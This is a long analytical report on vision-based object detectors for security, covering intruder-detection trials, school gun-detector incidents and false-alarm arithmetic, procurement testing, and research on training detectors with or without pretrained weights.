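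The guide defines crawling as moving flat on the ground at about 3 centimetres a second. At that speed, crossing a 10-metre strip takes five and a half minutes, so the 300 crawls needed for a 1 per cent limit would take almost 28 hours. Calculating the limit this way assumes that the attempts are independent. If one guard in one uniform does all the crawling on a dry night, the result may be a poor guide to how the system performs with somebody else in the rain.

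### Current detectors on unfamiliar images

Detectors have improved a great deal since the Squad X prototype, and an open-vocabulary model trained on web images has presumably seen people crawling. But Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Roboflow100-VL* that large collections will always lack some images, either because the owners keep them off the internet or because nobody had taken them when training ended. The first reason applies to footage from many guarded sites, and the second to the bombers with tyres on them.

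The team tested this with 100 datasets from Roboflow Universe, a website where people share labelled images. They chose subjects that are uncommon in web photographs, including X-rays, aerial views and industrial parts, with 564 classes in total. They spent 1,693 hours labelling, reviewing and preparing the data.

Given only the class names, GroundingDINO, an open-vocabulary detector, scored 49.2 mAP on ODinW-13, an older benchmark, and 16 on the new one. Both benchmarks came from Roboflow Universe, so the main difference was the choice of subjects. On difficult medical images, GroundingDINO and Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model, both scored below 2 mAP.

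These scores probably exaggerate the problem for a person detector. Robicheaux and colleagues deliberately included names that are hard to interpret, such as acronyms and the volleyball term "block". A model may have learned to recognise an object but fail to match it to the name, which is unlikely with "person". Like other mAP figures, the scores also can't be converted into a miss rate for people under tarpaulins.

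Their comparison with COCO is more directly useful to a buyer. Detectors with higher COCO scores didn't consistently do better on the new benchmark, and the team suspects that developers of recent YOLO models have tuned them too closely to COCO. The team tested YOLOv8 and YOLO11, so the result may not hold for YOLO26. Still, a gain of a point or two on COCO is weak evidence of better performance on a site's own footage.

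More pretraining data didn't reliably help either. Qwen2.5-VL and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than the specialised detectors despite having trained on far more data. The researchers attribute this partly to general models reporting boxes without a confidence score for each. Newer versions of both models may have narrowed the difference.

### Ways to close the gaps

The seventh day of the Squad X test revealed a weakness that six days of filming had left in place. Any organisation can run a similar trial by asking people to reach the camera undetected and rewarding those who succeed. Inventive testers are likely to find more weaknesses than staff working through a checklist, though a checklist makes it easier to repeat each approach often enough to estimate a miss rate. Root's account is good evidence that trials find gaps. The evidence that the team then closed them is weaker, since it consists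 of DARPA's statement that the next experiment went well.

Once a trial has found a gap, the team can collect images of exactly that scene and retrain. Robicheaux and colleagues provide some evidence that a few examples can help. They gave models about ten labelled objects per class, and fine-tuning on these worked better than including them in a prompt. After fine-tuning, GroundingDINO did best, beating every YOLO model by more than 10 points, which the researchers credit to its large-scale pretraining. This is a reason to start from a third-party model even when the team has its own images of the scenes that matter. However, the experiment covered new classes, and detecting a familiar class in a strange pose may need more or fewer examples.

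The new images also need to include ordinary scenes that resemble the trick. If every cardboard box in the training set has a Marine under it, the detector will probably raise false alarms for ordinary deliveries. Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, similarly says in *Sensing the Threat* that in military imagery, examples without the target often matter as much as those with it.

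When an opponent keeps changing tactics, retraining speed matters as much as image quality. Moore complained that developers update some models perhaps twice a year. If a fix for the tyres takes six months, she said, the opponent can put something else on the wings the next day. Greg Allen, who chaired the discussion, cited a colleague's view that Russian tactics in Ukraine change every week. Pierson adds that secrecy rules routinely keep developers from seeing the images they need for retraining. An organisation with its own cleared developers might avoid the resulting delay.

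Central Command's answer was to let users label new images and retrain a model without an engineer. About 100 vendors applied to supply such tools, and the command chose five for trials with five groups of users in October 2024. Moore presented the approach as a hypothesis and said it might be wrong. A model that has just learned about tyres may have become worse at something else, so the earlier tests need to be repeated after each update.

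Synthetic scenes are another option for events that are dangerous or tedious to film. Software can render a crawling figure in fog from 50 angles and draw the bounding boxes automatically. The detector may learn quirks of the rendering that real footage lacks, so the team has to measure any improvement on real footage. Someone also has to think of the scene first, and a team that didn't think to film a man behind a fir tree probably wouldn't have rendered one.

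A second kind of sensor can help even with approaches that nobody imagined. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommends combining sensors that work on different principles, because an intruder then has to defeat both at once. Suppose a site adds a buried cable that detects bodies moving through a radio field, and sounds the alarm if either the cable or the camera detects someone. With invented miss rates:

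| Approach | Camera | Buried cable | Both, if misses are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Crawling | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Under a cardboard box | 95% | 5% | 4.8% |

With the camera alone, an intruder under a box has a 95 per cent chance of getting past undetected. With both the camera and the cable, the intruder's best approach is to crawl, which has a 6 per cent chance of success. That chance could be as high as 10 per cent if whatever hides a crawling person from the camera also hides them from the cable, but it is still far lower than with the camera alone.

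The second sensor needs different blind spots from the first. Cardboard blocks most body heat, so a thermal camera might also have missed the two Marines in the box, but radio waves pass through cardboard easily.

If the site sounds the alarm when either sensor responds, it must accept the false alarms of both. The regulator's goal is no more than one false alarm a day for each zone, plus one alarm with a harmless cause such as an animal. Requiring both sensors to respond reduces false alarms, but in the example it raises the miss rate for crawling from 60 to 64 per cent. According to Stone, in *Knock, knock. Who's there?*, Squad X combined infrared scans with motion data so that soldiers could quickly confirm a threat, but Stone gives no miss rates. Such confirmation saves soldiers from chasing false alarms, but if the system checks the other sensors only after the camera has detected someone,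 it still misses any intruder the camera misses.

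## Gun detectors bought by American schools

Many American schools run software that searches their camera footage for guns. Omnilert, a Virginia company, has its detector in more than 600 schools across 50 districts, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*. Its competitor ZeroEyes, in Pennsylvania, has customers in 43 states. Unlike the DARPA team, which knew what was in its six days of footage, a school that buys one of these products receives alerts but not the weights or training images.

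An alert about a gun reaches responders only if the gun is in view of a camera that runs the detector, the model flags it, and reviewers confirm it. To outsiders, a failure at any of these steps can look like a mistake by the model.

### Antioch: a gun the detector may never have been shown

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville. He killed a 16-year-old student and then himself. Omnilert's detector was active at the school and raised no alarm.

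Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, told NBC News that the gun was not visible from where the cameras were and that the system had not failed to recognise a firearm, Futurism reports. Blake Mitchell, the company's vice president of marketing, later told Undark, more narrowly, that there were cameras at the location but the gunman did not brandish the weapon in view of "cameras running visual gun detection". That wording leaves open the possibility that a camera without the detector switched on recorded the gun. Mitchell added that Omnilert now recommends enabling detection on every eligible camera where feasible.

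If either account is right, the model never processed a picture of the gun, so even a detector with perfect training data would have missed it, and the shooting is not evidence of a fault in Omnilert's training images. The seller benefits from this explanation, but a school district spokesperson gave a similar one.

Even if the system had detected the gun at the first shot, the response would have come late. In a press release for the third generation of its product, Omnilert advertises detection in a fraction of a second, verification by its staff in as little as three seconds, and an automatic response, such as locking doors, two seconds later. If the ten shots were evenly spaced, the gunman would have fired three or four of them by then. To prevent the shooting, a camera would have had to see the gun before he began to fire, and no camera can see a pistol inside a bag or under a jacket.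 Critics of the district told Undark that metal detectors, which the school did not have, would probably have found the gun.

Antonyous Henin, a student whose arm was grazed by a bullet, sued Omnilert and the installer, System Integrations, in 2026. He alleges that Omnilert advertised "unparalleled reliability" and the ability to detect a weapon before anyone fires, when it knew or should have known about limitations that could cause missed detections in an emergency. On the facts reported so far, his case seems to be more about marketing and installation than about the model.

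### Kenwood: an alert that staff had already cancelled

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Omnilert's detector mistakenly flagged a 16-year-old, Taki Allen, as possibly carrying a gun at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He was holding a bag of Doritos while waiting outside with three friends after football practice. Police with guns drawn later handcuffed all four teenagers.

Most of the times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update*. The dispatch time comes from the students' legal complaint, as described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

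| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19:04 | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 19:05–19:06 | Three safety officials review the alert and cancel it |
| 19:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 19:21 | The police dispatch officers |
| 19:23 | The first officer arrives |

According to the complaint, the model's confidence was 90 per cent. Omnilert's own monitoring staff were the first people to review the image, and they repeated the model's error by approving it. A company spokesperson said the image closely resembled a gun. Police showed Allen the picture, and he thought it looked like a bag of crisps. According to the complaint, the three officials who cancelled the alert thought so too.

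It is unclear what the model responded to. Omnilert pointed to the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. Maryland's Inspector General for Education, who investigated after complaints, concluded that the bag had not triggered the alert. The inspector general's report, as quoted in The Baltimore Banner, attributed the perceived threat to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers near hip or pocket level. Someone with access to the model could test both explanations by editing the bag or the hand out of the frame and running the detector again. The Banner mentions no such test, and a school could not run one without the vendor's help.

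If the inspector general is right, the detector may have learned a shortcut, relying partly on how a person's hand is held instead of on the gun itself. The obvious remedy would be to train it on footage of many people holding phones, keys and snacks at the same angle, without a gun label. Omnilert may well have some of this footage already, but one false alarm isn't enough to tell how much.

The police arrived because people acted on an alert that had been cancelled. Under the district's procedure, its safety department validates or cancels each alert and calls the police only about validated ones. But 15 people, including 10 in the police department, had received the Kenwood notification, which the district says was only for their awareness. The principal opened the link in the text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. She told investigators that she noticed the cancellation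 only after police had cleared the school grounds. According to the inspector general's report, zooming in on a phone could make a user miss the cancellation message.

A better model might have avoided this alert, but the same procedure would still have applied to the next false one. The county had another false alarm that year. Patch's *Students Relocated After AI Reports Possible Gun At Parkville High* (2025) reports that police responded to an alert at a different school in the district and found no threat.

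The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train executives and police twice a year. Investigators were told that administrators had received training before the system went live, but couldn't confirm it because the district had no attendance logs.

The four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and several individuals in November 2026. They allege unreasonable search, false imprisonment and negligence, and want the court to stop the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and protocols. They also allege that the responding officers had the picture but did not examine it before drawing their guns, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. Omnilert said in 2025 that the system "operated as designed", but now says that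 what happened to the students should not have happened and that a cancelled alert must stay cancelled. The district still uses the detector in all its schools.

### The finding of no bias

All four students are Black, and Allen's grandfather believes that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias in the system. The Banner's explanation is that the software looks only at a moving object and doesn't consider a person's race or gender. ZeroEyes similarly argues that its own product carries no risk of bias based on skin colour because it doesn't use facial recognition.

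This reasoning is weak. A detector with no input for race can still make more mistakes with some people than with others, because it learns from pixels. If the training footage contained few dark-skinned hands holding phones, for example, the model might mistake a phone for a gun more often when the hand holding it is dark-skinned. Nothing published shows that this happened at Kenwood. To find out, an investigator could have people of different skin tones carry the same objects past the same camera, or compare false-alarm rates between groups in the district's records.

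### A clarinet in Florida

In the months after the Kenwood alert, ZeroEyes' system flagged a clarinet at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. The school went into a code red lockdown, and police came.

ZeroEyes sends each alert about a suspected gun to analysts at its own monitoring centre, who are supposed to confirm it before anyone notifies the school or the police. In *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, Jacobs describes a case in which this review apparently failed. The clarinet was in view, so camera placement was not the problem, and the reviewers had presumably approved the alert that led to the lockdown.

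The principal asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon at school, which suggests that the student may have been holding the clarinet like a rifle. If so, many people would have been unsure whether a still image showed a gun, and adding more clarinets to the training data might not have helped much.

Reviewers may also have had little context. ZeroEyes told Undark that its monitoring screens stay blank until the model identifies a gun, so its staff never watch a live feed. That protects pupils' privacy, but an analyst who sees only the flagged moment won't have seen the same student carry an instrument out of the music room. Vendors also compete on speed, and reviewers will presumably make more mistakes if they have three seconds to decide instead of a minute.

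### What the vendors disclose

Jacobs reports that ZeroEyes trained its model on images of more than 100 types of firearm. This helps in judging how likely the model is to miss a gun, because a model trained only on pistols might miss a shotgun. It is much less useful for predicting false alarms, which depend on what other objects, such as clarinets, umbrellas and drills, appeared in training without a gun label.

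Omnilert describes its data in more detail. At the time of the press release, the model was in its 38th revision after five years of development. The company says it trains on raw video from security cameras in real settings around the world, including footage from customers' deployments. It criticises competitors that use green screens or synthetic images, arguing that these contain artefacts that real footage lacks and so lead to more false positives. The argument is plausible, but in the release Omnilert does not state how many videos, sites or guns the data includes or what share of the footage comes from schools, and it does not compare its model with one trained on synthetic data.

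Neither company gives a miss rate or false-alarm rate in these statements. Omnilert calls its accuracy "unmatched in the industry", and ZeroEyes says it has identified more than 1,000 fake and real guns. To interpret that total, a school would need to know how many of the guns were real, how many the detector missed, and how many harmless objects it flagged. Seminole County, the Florida district in the clarinet incident, pays $250,000 for its subscription and declined to say whether the system had ever stopped a threat.

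A school also can't check whether a vendor measured accuracy on the same cameras that supplied the training footage. If the school receives only alerts, it can't scan the detector for a backdoor either.

Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University who co-wrote a 2024 paper on the limits of visual weapons detection, told Undark that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint but that their real-world performance is still unknown. Citing that paper, Undark also reports little or no empirical evidence that such systems prevent shootings in places like schools.

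### The case for accepting false alarms

The vendors have a reasonable argument. Omnilert says it deliberately sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. It also presents the detector as one layer of a school's safety plan. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) reports that one district's system identified six real firearms. In Baltimore County, the councilman who had demanded a review said afterwards that officials had shown him cases in which Omnilert's information helped prevent bad outcomes.

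A short formula shows when the argument holds. If *p* is the chance that a flagged object is a gun, *B* the benefit of catching one, and *C* the cost of a false alarm, sending the image for review is worthwhile when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

When *C* is a minute of a safety officer's time, even a *p* of one in a thousand is probably enough. But some false alarms get past the reviewers. If *r* is the chance of that and *H* is the harm done when armed police confront a child, then

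*C* = cost of review + *r* × *H*

At Kenwood *H* was large and could easily have been larger. An officer told the students that running away "would have been a real problem". A district can lower *r* without changing the model by changing who receives alerts. Reducing the number of false alarms is mostly up to the vendor.

### False alarms in continuous video

A detector that runs all day has an enormous number of chances to be wrong. One camera at 15 frames a second produces

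15 × 60 × 60 × 24 = 1,296,000 frames a day.

A model that was right about 99.99 per cent of frames would raise about 130 false alarms per camera per day if each wrong frame set off an alert. The table gives the daily number for much lower error rates. Its last column uses the 9,500 cameras that the inspector general counted in Baltimore County (the district says "over 7,000").

| False alarms per frame | 1 camera | 100 cameras | 9,500 cameras |
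|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.13 | 13 | 1,231 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.013 | 1.3 | 123 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0013 | 0.13 | 12 |

The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, told WMAR-2 News that Baltimore County has 12 false positives a day. He has an interest in a high figure, but it is consistent with the inspector general's finding that staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023. If all 9,500 cameras run at 15 frames a second, 12 a day is about one false alarm per billion frames, or one per camera roughly every two years. That rate is remarkably low, but district staff still have to deal with a dozen false alarms a day.

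The model's own false-alarm rate could be considerably higher, because Omnilert's monitoring staff may discard some detections before the district gets them. The frames are also far from independent. A crisp packet that looks like a gun for two seconds appears in 30 frames, but a sensible system would raise only one alert. Requiring a detection in several consecutive frames removes errors caused by flicker or compression and delays the alert by only a fraction of a second, but it does little about a lookalike object that stays in view.

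Omnilert advertises that its high frame rate gives it three to five times more chances per second to detect a gun than other products have. Analyzing more frames also creates more chances for a false alarm.

Press reports often simplify the inspector general's main figure. The Banner reported that fewer than 1 per cent of alerts required staff to notify law enforcement. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reported a finding that more than 99 per cent were false positives. The two figures may be close, but they measure different things, because a toy gun or a police officer's holstered pistol could trigger an alert that needs no police response even though the model recognised the shape correctly. To know how well its detector works, a district would have to record what each flagged object turned out to be.

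The low share of useful alerts also helps explain how a false alarm can have a confidence score of 90 per cent. Suppose a vendor adjusts the scores on test images, half of which contain a gun, so that 9 in 10 objects scored at 0.9 are guns. A score of 0.9 then reflects evidence that favours a gun by 9 to 1. In a school, perhaps only 1 in 10,000 of the handheld objects the model examines is a gun. The same evidence then gives odds of 9 to 9,999 that the object is a gun, or a chance of about 0.09 per cent. A principal who reads "90 per cent" on a phone is unlikely to make that correction, so it may be better not to display the score.

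### A district that tested the detector itself

On 31 August 2022, a Californian school district had officers carry weapons past its own cameras to test Omnilert. The results are in EUSD's *Omnilert Gun Detection*:

| Camera | Detections | Tester's comments |
|---|---|---|
| School car park 1 | 0 | Missed an officer holding up a weapon well within the advertised range |
| School car park 2 | 2 | Both after low light had ended, though an officer carried a rifle in view for a long time |
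| School lobby | At least 2 | None as officers came through the public entrance; missed a clearly visible rifle |
| District office entrance | 3 | Older camera; alerts came slowly |
| District office lobby | 7 | Expected many more |

These results don't give a miss rate because the tester didn't count how many times an armed officer came into view. They may also make the detector look worse than it was. One detection is enough to raise an alarm, so seven detections in the lobby might be a success even if the model missed the officers most of the time. Omnilert has also revised its model since the test.

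The test was still worth doing, because it revealed differences between cameras that a single accuracy figure would not show. The first car park camera produced no alerts. The tester wondered whether the boxes that the camera itself drew around moving objects had interfered with detection. Such boxes could easily be absent from a vendor's training footage. In the school lobby, the tester attributed the missed detections at the entrance to where the camera was mounted.

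Distance mattered too. The tester accepted one miss because the officer was so far away that a foot of the scene covered only about 20 pixels. At that resolution, a 7-inch pistol is about 12 pixels long. Omnilert says a standard Nvidia RTX 4060 graphics card can process 55 high-definition streams at 15 frames a second, which leaves about 1.2 milliseconds per frame. A detector working that fast probably shrinks each frame or examines only parts of it closely. Shrinking the frame to a third of its width would leave the pistol 4 pixels long, too small for any reviewer to recognise either.

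### What a buyer could demand

Most schools can't realistically build their own detector. Baltimore County's contract costs $2.6 million over three years, or about $870,000 a year, which could pay for a small team. That team would need footage of armed people in school corridors, a model accurate enough to keep false alarms to a dozen a day across thousands of cameras, and reviewers on duty whenever the system runs. Districts have much more control over the terms on which they buy a detector.

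The most useful condition a school can set is a trial on its own cameras before it signs a long contract. The trial has to measure misses and false alarms separately. False alarms show up in normal operation, but a gun that nobody noticed leaves no record. Only staged tests can therefore measure the miss rate. When no pupils are present, people should carry replicas or unloaded weapons past the cameras, first with the gun raised, then held low against the leg, then half covered by a sleeve. Guns are easier to detect in an empty corridor than in a crowded one, so staff could stand in for the usual crowd.

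If a detector catches the gun in all 30 test appearances, the rule of three puts its miss rate below about 10 per cent for that kind of appearance. Testing each of 9,500 cameras 30 times would take 285,000 walks, so a large district would have to group its cameras by height, lighting and age and test a few from each group thoroughly. Staff could still walk past every camera once with a replica to confirm that detection is switched on and alerts arrive. At two minutes per camera, this would take about 317 hours, and it would address the doubt that remained about Antioch after Omnilert's statement.

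To check for false alarms, the school can run the detector for a month with alerts going only to the people evaluating it. At Baltimore County's reported rate, 100 cameras should produce about four false alarms in that time. A count of four is too low for a precise estimate, since it is consistent with a long-run average of about one to ten a month, but it is enough to rule out a system that would raise 13 a day.

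The school should keep the trial footage so it can replay the clips after each revision and check whether the detector still finds the guns it found before. Omnilert made 38 revisions in five years, or about one every seven weeks. The contract would have to require the vendor to announce updates and accept recorded video.

Vendors could disclose more about training data without handing over the images. A buyer might ask how many sites and cameras the footage came from, how much of it shows schools, how much was filmed at night, and which harmless objects the vendor added after false alarms. The buyer can also ask for test results from sites left out of training. To produce them, the vendor trains on footage from all sites but one, tests on that one, and repeats this for each site. A large drop compared with the usual test would suggest that the model has learned what particular corridors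 look like. The contract should also settle whether the vendor may use footage of the school's own pupils in the next revision, which raises separate legal questions.

The district could set conditions on how people handle alerts, requiring that police receive only those its own safety staff have validated and that a cancellation replace the original image instead of arriving as a separate text. Monthly figures should include the total number of detections, how many the vendor's reviewers rejected, how many the district cancelled, and what each object turned out to be. Without the first two figures, a vendor could hide a worsening model for some time by hiring more reviewers.

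Finally, the buyer needs a right to cancel. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission settled with Evolv, which sells AI-based entry scanners to schools, over allegations that it had deceptively advertised the scanners' ability to detect weapons. The settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims and required it to let schools cancel their contracts. A district can write a similar right into its contract from the start, tied to the miss and false-alarm rates measured in its trial. It should also refuse any clause that stops it from publishing those results. If the 50 districts that use Omnilert each staged 30 comparable tests of the same version and shared the results, they would have 1,500 tests between them, enough to detect a miss rate far too low for any one district to find alone.

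## Experiments on training a detector without a pretrained model

An organisation with its own engineers can build a detector instead of buying one, but it will usually still start from someone else's weights, and a backdoor in those weights can survive fine-tuning. Training from scratch, starting with random weights, avoids inheriting such a backdoor. How much accuracy the detector loses as a result depends mainly on how many labelled images the organisation has.

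### Random weights on the full COCO dataset

In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) tested whether a good detector needs a backbone pretrained on ImageNet, as most researchers then assumed. The standard version of ImageNet has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The researchers trained Mask R-CNN, a close relative of Faster R-CNN, from ImageNet weights and from random ones, keeping nearly all the settings that earlier developers had chosen for pretrained models.

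The first of their two changes was to normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network in a workable range. The usual method estimates this range from the images in the current batch. Detectors process large images, so only about two fit on each graphics processor, which is too few for a reliable estimate. A pretrained model can reuse the estimates from its pretraining, but a model with random weights has none. The team therefore used one method that normalises each image separately and another that pools the estimates across processors.

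The second change was longer training, because a model that starts from random weights has to learn the edges and textures that a pretrained backbone already detects. The table gives COCO mAP for the smaller of the two main models.

| Passes over COCO | From random weights | From ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|
| about 24 | 36.8 | 40.3 |
| about 36 | 39.5 | 40.8 |
| about 48 | 40.6 | 40.9 |
| about 60 | 40.7 | 40.9 |
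| about 72 | 41.3 | 41.1 |

Pretraining gave no advantage after 72 passes over the training data, though it gave a 3.5-point advantage after 24, a typical length for fine-tuning. A much larger model scored 50.9 from random weights and 50.3 from ImageNet weights. The two main models scored about a point higher from random weights when a predicted box had to overlap the labelled one by at least 0.75. He and colleagues suggest that pretraining on ImageNet, which trains a model to name objects, does little to help it locate them.

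Training a detector from scratch takes more passes over COCO, but it processes about as many pixels in total as pretraining a backbone and then fine-tuning. Training from scratch takes 72 passes over COCO's 118,000 images, or 8.5 million image views. The pretrained model needs 24 passes over COCO plus about 100 over ImageNet, or 131 million views. COCO images are about 21 times larger than ImageNet images in training, however, so both routes process between 9 and 9.5 trillion pixels. When an organisation downloads a backbone, someone else has already done about two-thirds of that work, so an organisation that starts from scratch has to train its detector for about three times as long.

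### Where training from scratch collapses

He et al. then repeated the comparison on smaller subsets of COCO. They tuned the training settings for the pretrained model and used the same settings for the model trained from scratch, which if anything put the latter at a disadvantage.

| Training images | From random weights | From ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
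| 10,000 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| 3,500 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 9.9 |

With 10,000 images, the model with random weights matched the pretrained model but needed 220,000 training steps, compared with 60,000 for the pretrained model. With 1,000 images, it fitted its training images as well as the pretrained model did but did far worse on new ones, so it had largely memorised them. Tuning the settings for it raised its score only to 5.4.

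With 10,000 training images, the detector trained from scratch kept up with the pretrained one, but both scored about 15 points lower than when trained on all of COCO. With a dataset of about that size, an organisation gains far more from labelling additional images than from downloading pretrained weights. *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training* (2020) also found that pretraining helps less as the labelled dataset grows.

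Whether a dataset is large enough for training from scratch probably depends more on its number of labelled objects than its number of images. On PASCAL VOC, with 15,000 training images, the detector scored 77.6 starting from random weights and 82.7 starting from ImageNet weights, and longer training did not close the gap. He and colleagues suspect that VOC has too few objects, about 2.3 per image against 7 in COCO. Based on these averages, training from scratch fell behind pretraining at roughly 25,000 labelled objects (3,500 COCO images) and 35,000 (15,000 VOC images), but kept up at roughly 70,000 (10,000 COCO images).

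These three results give only a rough idea of the threshold. A camera above a quiet car park may record one person in most of the frames worth labelling, so 10,000 of its images could fall well short. But a detector that only has to find people has less to learn than one with 80 classes. He and colleagues also trained models to locate people's body joints, and the model that started from random weights matched the pretrained one after about 24 passes. That test used the full COCO dataset, so it doesn't show how few images would have been enough.

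### Transformer detectors and larger backbones

Many current detectors use transformers, a design that relates each part of an image to the others. *Revisiting Real-Time Detection Transformer with Efficient Encoder Design* (Huang, Kane and colleagues, 2026) found that the fast versions of these detectors depend on a few backbones pretrained on four million unlabelled images and then on ImageNet. The backbones' developers have not released the four million images.

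One such detector, RT-DETRv2-L, dropped from 53.4 to 51.6 on COCO when its backbone was pretrained only on ImageNet. The drop can't be attributed to the unreleased images alone, because the test also removed knowledge distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs. Huang and colleagues then designed a new backbone and reached 54.3 using only ImageNet and COCO. The new backbone made up for the missing images, but every model in this comparison still started from ImageNet weights.

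Other developers have moved towards larger and less transparent collections. *RF-DETR* (2025) describes a fast transformer detector that gained 2 per cent when its developers switched to DINOv2, the predecessor of Meta's DINOv3 backbone. Meta trained DINOv2 on 142 million images, according to *Evaluating General Purpose Vision Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2023). Meta chose about 100 million of these from images scraped from the web because they resembled ImageNet.

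DINOv3's score of 66.1 on COCO also took more outside data than one might expect with a frozen backbone. Siméoni and colleagues considered COCO too small to train the 100 million weights on top of the backbone, so they trained those on Objects365 first. An organisation with only a few thousand labelled images is unlikely to get a similar result. DINOv3's lead over other detectors was clearest on COCO-O, which shows COCO's classes in unfamiliar styles and conditions. Performance on COCO-O may matter more for a guarded site than the COCO score.

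DINOv3 scores 66.1, about 15 points above the 50.9 that He and colleagues reached from random weights, but an unknown share of that gap comes from seven years of better design and a backbone with 6.7 billion weights. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much performance is lost by refusing outside weights. A fair estimate would require training a current detector with and without pretrained weights, for long enough, on the same labelled images.

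*Pretraining Helps When Capacity Allows* (Muralidharan, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) compares training the same very small detectors from random weights, from ImageNet weights, and from weights pretrained on ImageNet and then COCO. The detectors' backbones have between 17,000 and 3.6 million weights, and some of the detectors would fit on a microcontroller. One of the datasets, LLVIP, consists of surveillance images of people, with 12,025 pairs of colour and infrared images for training.

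The team fine-tuned the detectors on colour images, then tested them on infrared images or on a different dataset. Pretraining on both ImageNet and COCO worked best for the larger backbones. For models with fewer than about 100,000 weights, the benefit of ImageNet pretraining was around zero. A battery-powered sensor with a tiny detector could therefore do without third-party pretrained weights with little loss in performance, but someone building a detector of ordinary size can't assume the same.

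### Fine-tuning a third-party detector

The easiest option is to fine-tune a complete detector. On the 100 datasets of Roboflow100-VL, fine-tuned versions of RF-DETR scored between 57.8 and 63.3 mAP, while GroundingDINO, given only the class names, scored 16. The detectors differ, but most of the gap presumably comes from the labelled examples used for fine-tuning.

An organisation can also adapt a detector to one camera without labelling anything by hand. *Self-Supervised Fixed-Scene Adaptation for Object-Detection in Real-Time Surveillance* (Justad, 2026), a master's thesis written with the camera maker Axis, tested this on YOLO11 and RF-DETR in more than 3,400 training runs. The detector labels the camera's footage itself. To catch people it would normally miss, the software cuts each frame into tiles, enlarges them, and tracks objects forwards and backwards through the video. If a person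 is clear in one frame and half hidden in the next, the software can label them in both.

This improved every type of detector tested, and a small adapted model could compete with a larger general one. However, the performance of models adapted to a scene in summer declined relative to unadapted models in winter. Justad ran each configuration only once per scene, so the average gains are more reliable than the result for any one camera.

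When training starts from a pretrained detector, the provenance of the starting weights remains unknown on at least two levels. With RF-DETR, these are the images used to train the detector and the 142 million used to train its DINOv2 backbone. If the detector also labels the footage, the objects it misses remain unlabeled in the new training data.

### One's own labels on a backbone trained on public images

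A more cautious team can start from a pretrained backbone whose training images are published and train the rest of the detector on its own labelled boxes. For RT-DETRv2-L, giving up the unreleased images and distillation lowered the score by 1.8 points, but with the newer backbone there was no loss. Both results come from detectors trained on all of COCO, and the loss could be larger for a team with only a few thousand labelled images.

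The choice of public images matters more when the team has few of its own. *Generalized Small Object Detection* (2026) compared a backbone pretrained on TinySet-9M, a large collection of small objects, with one pretrained on ImageNet. The TinySet-9M backbone did better on small objects in several new datasets, including two of people, and its advantage grew as the fine-tuning dataset shrank. *Smelly, dense, and spreaded* (2025), a study of smell-related objects in artworks, concludes that good results on small objects require pretraining on a detection dataset. ImageNet labels mostly name one object per photograph, so they provide little training for detecting a distant figure in a large scene.

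A team that doubts whether the published images produced the downloaded weights can repeat the pretraining. ImageNet is small enough to make this realistic, and Muralidharan and colleagues pretrained all 15 of their small backbones on it themselves. The team still won't know the history of the photographs, which came from the web. It can look at any of them, but nobody is likely to inspect 1.28 million closely enough to notice a few that an attacker had altered.

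### Pretraining on one's own unlabelled footage

A site with cameras records far more footage than its team could label. Self-supervised pretraining, the approach behind DINOv3, can use this footage without labels. In one simple exercise, described in *A Survey of Self-Supervised and Few-Shot Object Detection* (2021), the model predicts the relative position of two pieces cut from the same image. The team then adds the rest of the detector and trains it on the images it has labelled.

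*Self-EMD* (2020) tested whether a backbone could learn without labels from COCO, the same dataset later used to train the detector. BYOL, an earlier method, trains a model to produce matching features for two altered versions of an image. This works well on ImageNet, where one object usually fills the picture. In a cluttered scene, two crops may show different objects, so matching them can be misleading. Self-EMD compares the crops region by region instead. After pretraining, the researchers trained each detector on COCO's labels.

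| Pretraining | COCO mAP |
|---|---|
| ImageNet, with labels | 39.1 |
| ImageNet, no labels, BYOL | 39.9 |
| ImageNet, no labels, Self-EMD | 40.0 |
| COCO, no labels, BYOL | 38.8 |
| COCO, no labels, Self-EMD | 39.8 |

With Self-EMD, COCO's images worked about as well as ImageNet's, though ImageNet has more than ten times as many. Adding another 123,000 unlabelled COCO images improved the result.

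The detectors behind these scores were trained on all 118,000 labelled images, so the scores aren't evidence that unlabelled footage can replace labels. Training also lasted only about 12 passes through the images, and He and colleagues had found that with so many labels, a detector starting from random weights can eventually catch up with a pretrained one. Self-EMD may therefore mostly have saved training time. A team with only 2,000 labelled images would need a test using about that many to know whether the method would help them.

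COCO's photographs are also far more varied than a site's footage. A fixed camera records the same wall all day, and a backbone may learn less from a million frames of it than from a few thousand different scenes. A newer comparison, *A Self-Supervised Approach for Enhanced Feature Representations in Object Detection Tasks* (2026), is also less favourable. Its detectors with a backbone trained on unlabelled COCO images were worse at naming objects than those with an ImageNet backbone, on every measure and dataset. The paper attributes this partly to COCO's smaller size.

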